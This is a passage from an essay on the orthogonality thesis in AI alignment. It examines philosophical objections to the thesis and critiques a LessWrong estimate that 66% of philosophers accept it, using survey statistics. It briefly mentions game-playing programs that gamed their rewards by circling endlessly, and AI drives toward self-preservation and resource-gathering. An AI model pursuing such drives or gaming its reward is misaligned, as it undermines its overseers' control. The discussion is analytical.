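None of this shows that the machine would be less capable. Bad sight makes an owl worse at catching mice, but a ruthless person can still be a very good planner. An Aristotelian or a Kantian would need a further claim about how minds work to reject the capability reading. Dung discusses one such claim, Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If they do, taking away a machine's moral sensitivity could seriously damage its general intelligence. Railton points to cognitive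 deficits in psychopaths.

Railton doesn't say that an amoral superintelligence is impossible, and some evidence points the other way. Dung notes that developers can train systems to maximize almost any reward, including a meaningless one. Game-playing programs have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever. Dung leaves open whether the wide range of abilities a superintelligence needs could also develop under almost any reward.

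### Rejecting the thesis without moral realism

Some objections to the thesis don't involve moral truth. Nick Land, a philosopher who argued against the thesis on his blog *Outside in*, agrees with its defenders that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself, gather resources and become more efficient. These aims are often called "Omohundro drives", after the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Land claims that they are the only real purposes, a view that Pollack quotes and criticizes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. Land argues that every final goal in nature began as a useful means that creatures came to want for its own sake.

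This account of where goals come from, which Pollack finds plausible, may well be true, but it doesn't support Land's conclusion. Humans evolved to want sex and sweet food because these helped our ancestors to reproduce, yet many people now use contraception when they have sex, and many eat sweet food even when it contributes to diabetes. Once a means becomes a final goal, it can lose its connection to whatever made it useful, roughly as the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect. How goals arose in nature also doesn't limit what engineers can build.

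A better version of the argument is that agents that care only about increasing their own intelligence and power might defeat agents that stop to make paperclips. But a patient paperclip maximizer would also build up its power first and make the paperclips later. Even if it lost, the fact that such agents don't last wouldn't show that they can't exist.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also argues on evolutionary grounds that completely separating intelligence from values is highly unrealistic. This objection, too, is more convincing about which minds are likely than about which are possible.

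*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives counterexamples only to a strong version of the thesis, on which almost any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in every environment. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI orders a paperclip maximizer to start caring about ecosystems instead. The more powerful AI will destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it can find if the maximizer refuses, but will make and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites its own final goal. The example doesn't refute a weaker version of the thesis, on which the goal and the intelligence only have to be compatible in some environment, and Bostrom's phrase "in principle" requires no more than that.

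## How have writers on AI alignment used the numbers?

*How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis?* puts the figure at 66%. It was posted on LessWrong, a forum with a lot of writing about AI alignment, and relies on the 2009 survey, which had no question on practical reason. Other LessWrong writers have used the surveys more loosely, sometimes as a guide to what philosophers think and sometimes as evidence that they are bad at philosophy.

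### Where the 66% comes from

The post starts from a rival to the orthogonality thesis that its author calls the "heterogonality thesis", the claim that any possible agent with enough intelligence would pursue only one set of motivations. The author argues that this follows from moral realism and motivational internalism. This is the argument from morality without its last step, the claim that moral motivation outweighs every other kind.

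The author then wrote a short program to count who held which views. It downloaded the answers of every survey respondent who had agreed to make them public and recorded each person's position on moral realism, cognitivism and internalism, treating "accept" and "lean toward" alike. The author excluded anyone who gave some other answer to any of the three questions, reasoning that nobody can know whether such a person accepts the thesis.

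Three questions with two positions each give eight combinations. The program counted people who were realists, cognitivists and internalists as rejecting the orthogonality thesis. It counted people with any of the other seven combinations as accepting it.

The post originally gave the result as 66.42512077294685%. The author rounded it after a commenter complained that most of the digits meant nothing. The simplest fraction that produces the original digits is 275/414, so the program must have counted 414 people or a multiple of that. If it was 414, chance alone could have moved the result by four or five points in either direction, even in a random sample.

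The sample wasn't random, since it included only people who had chosen to publish their answers. The program also didn't check whether they were professional philosophers, and about a third of the people who took the 2009 survey were students or undergraduates. Describing the result as "66% of philosophers" therefore overstates what it shows.

The program would also have dropped the 35.3% of the 931 philosophers in the 2009 target group who gave an "other" answer on moral motivation. If 66% of the rest counted as accepting the thesis, they would make up at most 43% of the whole group.

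### What the commenters said

Some objections imply that 66% is too low. One commenter pointed out that a powerful optimizer might never believe the correct morality, even if there is one. This led to a long exchange about whether calling a morality "objectively correct" means that every intelligent agent could be persuaded of it. Some realists do mean that, as one participant said, but the post's argument works only if all of them do. Another commenter doubted that an AI would have any incentive to look for moral truths.

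The most useful comment made three objections:

- Philosophers' views may not be consistent with one another.
- Someone could reject the orthogonality thesis without being both a realist and an internalist.
- Many philosophers probably had humans in mind when they answered the question about internalism.

The commenter gave their own views as an example of the third problem. They thought internalism was true of almost all humans, leaned toward moral realism, and accepted the orthogonality thesis for AI. The program would have counted them as rejecting the thesis.

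Correcting for the first objection could raise or lower the 66% figure. For instance, the program counts a realist non-cognitivist as accepting the thesis, even though realism and non-cognitivism don't fit together. The second objection implies that 66% is too high. Another commenter gave the example of Nick Land, who rejects the thesis for reasons unrelated to morality.

The author replied, "All your objections are correct and important", and suggested that the true figure could be from 50% to 80%. He or she gave no calculation for this range, but partly answered the second objection by saying that most people who expect all intelligent agents to converge on one set of motivations would call that set "morality". That is probably right about most philosophers, but it doesn't make them all realists. A Kantian might think that every rational agent is committed to the moral law and still choose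 "anti-realism" on the survey, because on this view the law comes from rational agency and not from independent moral facts.

A commenter who disliked the word "heterogonality" also raised a bigger problem. The claim that intelligence leaves an agent's goals completely open and the claim that it leads to a single set of goals are both extreme, and many views lie between them. Someone might think that intelligence rules out some goals, or makes them less likely, and still leaves thousands of others. The post counts this person as a supporter of the orthogonality thesis, along with everyone else who doesn't believe that intelligence leads to a single set of goals.

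People can accept a claim before anyone names it, and Hume accepted something close to the orthogonality thesis in the eighteenth century. So one commenter's objection, which doubted that a 2009 survey could provide much evidence about a thesis named in 2012, seems weak.

### Does the arithmetic hold up?

The 66% is close to what one would expect from the published 2009 results if the two views were independent. Bourget and Chalmers report that, with "other" answers left out, 67.0% of the target group were moral realists and 54.0% were internalists. About 36% (0.67 × 0.54) would then hold both views, and 64% would not.

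Realism and internalism weren't quite independent, because realists were somewhat more likely than anti-realists to be externalists. If we treat the 2009 correlation of 0.194 as a correlation between yes-or-no answers, the estimated share of realist internalists falls by 0.194 × √(0.67 × 0.33 × 0.54 × 0.46), or between four and five percentage points. About 68% then don't hold both views. The post's figure falls between these two estimates, so its unusual sample doesn't seem to have distorted the result much.

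The range is much wider without any assumption about how the two views are related. If 67% of a group are realists and 54% are internalists, between 21% and 54% must be both. That means between 46% and 79% do not hold both views, which happens to be close to the author's range of 50% to 80%. This range reflects only uncertainty about how many people hold both views, and the commenters' objections would apply even if that number were known exactly.

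### What if nobody is left out?

Of all 1,785 respondents in 2020, 59.8% endorsed moral realism and 32.8% endorsed internalism. These totals allow the following shares:

| How the two views overlap | Realist internalists | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 32.8% | 67.2% |
| As if independent | 19.6% | 80.4% |
| As little as possible | 0% | 100% |

The middle row is the most plausible. The cross-tabulations suggest that roughly 65% of internalists are realists. Since 32.8% of the philosophers surveyed are internalists, about 21% hold both views, the combination that the post treats as a rejection of the orthogonality thesis.

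About 38% of all respondents, nearly half of the other four in five, endorsed neither internalism nor externalism. Many of them said that they were undecided or didn't know the issue well enough, so the other four in five can't all be counted as supporters of the thesis.

Hardly any of the "other" answers on moral motivation in 2009 bear on the orthogonality thesis. Bourget and Chalmers break down the 35.3% who gave them: 14.8 percentage points came from people who were insufficiently familiar with the issue, 6.0 from the undecided, 4.8 from people who found the question too unclear, 3.5 from people who held an intermediate view, and 2.1 from people who skipped it.

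The rest of the "everyone else" group did take a side on motivation, but some of them may reject the thesis for other reasons, as the Kantian anti-realist does. Some realist internalists also accept the thesis, like the commenter who thought internalism was true only of humans. So the share of philosophers who reject the thesis could be higher or lower than the share who are realist internalists.

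### What if the post had used practical reason?

The same method would have given nearly the opposite result. In 2020, 697 people endorsed exactly one of the three views of practical reason, and 251 of them (36%) were Humeans. A program that dropped everyone else and counted only Humeans as accepting the orthogonality thesis would report that 64% of philosophers reject it.

That headline would be no better than the post's, because a Kantian or an Aristotelian can reject the orthogonality thesis as a claim about rationality and still accept it as a claim about capability.

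Someone could also count philosophers as rejecting the thesis if they are either realist internalists or non-Humeans. Among people who took a side in 2020, about 36% would be realist internalists if realism and internalism were independent. If Humeans were as likely as anyone else to be realist internalists, 23% of philosophers would count as supporters of the thesis. Humeans are less likely than others to be realists, so the share of supporters is probably higher, but it can't be above 36%, the share of Humeans.

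An analyst could therefore report that 66%, 36% or about 30% of philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis, depending on which survey questions they use, and could defend each choice. The variation comes mostly from how the analyst interprets the thesis and very little from what philosophers think.

### Can people guess what philosophers think?

Most people who discuss what philosophers believe don't do any arithmetic. In an earlier LessWrong discussion of the thesis, a reader asked what percentage of philosophers reject it. The reader had always found it obvious and had trouble seeing why anyone except perhaps a theist would disagree. Another participant replied that a strict moral rationalist, such as a Kantian, would probably reject it, but that such people were practically extinct.

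In 2020, 18.9% of those who answered the question on practical reason endorsed the Kantian view. There were already signs of support for it in 2009, when Bourget and Chalmers asked respondents which dead philosophers they identified with. Kant came third with 113 people, after Hume (139) and Aristotle (118). Not all of these 113 would say that morality can be derived from reason alone, but more than a few probably would.

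A commenter in the same discussion did cite the survey, and was puzzled that about 35% of philosophers were neither internalists nor externalists, since externalism is usually defined as the denial of internalism. The commenter guessed that these philosophers meant "don't know". The 2009 breakdown shows that the guess was mostly right.

It is tempting to think that asking a philosopher would have settled the matter. The metasurvey, the poll in which Bourget and Chalmers had members of the target group guess the 2009 results, suggests otherwise. With "other" answers left out, the guesses compare with the results as follows:

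| View | Average guess | Actual result | Typical individual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 52.9% | 67.0% | 17.4 points |
| Cognitivism | 60.1% | 79.5% | 21.3 points |
| Internalism | 54.0% | 54.0% | 12.1 points |

Philosophers expected their colleagues to be almost evenly divided on moral realism, though realists outnumbered anti-realists by two to one. On internalism, the average guess was exactly right, but only because guesses that were too high and too low cancelled out. The typical philosopher's guess was still off by 12 points.

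Across all the questions, philosophers slightly underestimated how popular their own views were, by 2.5 points on average, so the errors didn't come from exaggerating support for their own side. Those outside the target group were typically off by 16.7 points, a little more than those inside it.

Bourget and Chalmers argue that such mistakes affect how philosophers work. A philosopher who thinks that most colleagues reject a claim may leave it out of a paper, or spend pages defending it, when most of them would have accepted it without argument. Similarly, a writer on AI alignment who thinks that no philosophers are Kantians any more might see no reason to answer Kantian arguments.

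### What would a majority prove?

If a future survey did ask about the orthogonality thesis and 70% of philosophers accepted it, should that make anyone more confident that it is true?

There is a decent case that philosophers' opinions should carry some weight here. Philosophers have spent years on questions that most people have considered only briefly, including whether reason can criticize an agent's final goals, and they know the standard objections to their own views. About half of the philosophers who answered in 2020 preferred an Aristotelian or Kantian answer to the Humean one. That doesn't show that the Humean answer is wrong, but it should give pause to anyone who finds it obvious, and it is a good reason to suspect that the other side has arguments worth reading.

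Bourget and Chalmers don't make this case themselves, and one problem with it is knowing which experts to trust. In 2020, among respondents who took a side, 78% of specialists in philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. The survey can't show how much of this gap comes from expertise and how much from believers choosing the field. Anyone who wanted to defer to specialists in ethics would face the same problem.

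Some LessWrong writers treat the results as evidence against the profession. One writer, reviewing the 2020 results, judged fields partly by how many of their members believed in God, on the assumption that atheism is correct and that this is easy to see. A researcher who studies ordinary people's views on the nature of morality commented on the post that the number of moral realists, especially non-naturalists, showed that something was wrong with academic philosophy.

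The reviewer disagreed about moral realism because people mean so many different things by it. The reviewer compared morality to the rules of baseball, which people invented but nobody can change at will and still be playing baseball. On this view, one philosopher might call morality "real" and another "not real" without disagreeing about anything important. The researcher had found plenty of evidence that ordinary people interpret questions about morality differently, but thought philosophers use the term consistently enough for the criticism to stand.

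The survey's more detailed question supports each of them in part. More than a quarter of those who answered it endorsed non-naturalism, which is hard to reconcile with thinking that morality is like baseball. Naturalist realism is broader and could include people who think so. The difference matters for the orthogonality thesis because realists who think morality is like baseball can easily accept that a machine whose only goal is paperclips might know every moral rule and have no interest in following any of them.

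If critics judge philosophers by whether they give the right answers, and always count disagreement against them, no survey could change the critics' minds. The reviewer responded to this problem when discussing Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two when a very good predictor has already filled them according to what it expects you to do. Most decision theorists who take a side would take both boxes, and the reviewer thinks they are wrong. When a reader suggested considering whether the experts might be right, the reviewer replied that someone who already understands the experts' arguments shouldn't also count their authority, since that would count the same evidence twice.

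This is correct if the person has understood the arguments. But people who misunderstand an argument usually think they understand it, and disagreement with experts is one of the few warning signs they get. The reviewer had at least studied the debate about Newcomb's problem in detail. A reader who has always found the orthogonality thesis obvious, and can't think why anyone would reject it, has much less justification for ignoring what philosophers think.

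How much philosophers' opinions should count also depends on which reading of the orthogonality thesis is at issue. Philosophers of action are the right people to ask about the rationality reading. The capability reading is partly about how minds and learning systems work, and expertise in Aristotle's ethics doesn't help much with that.
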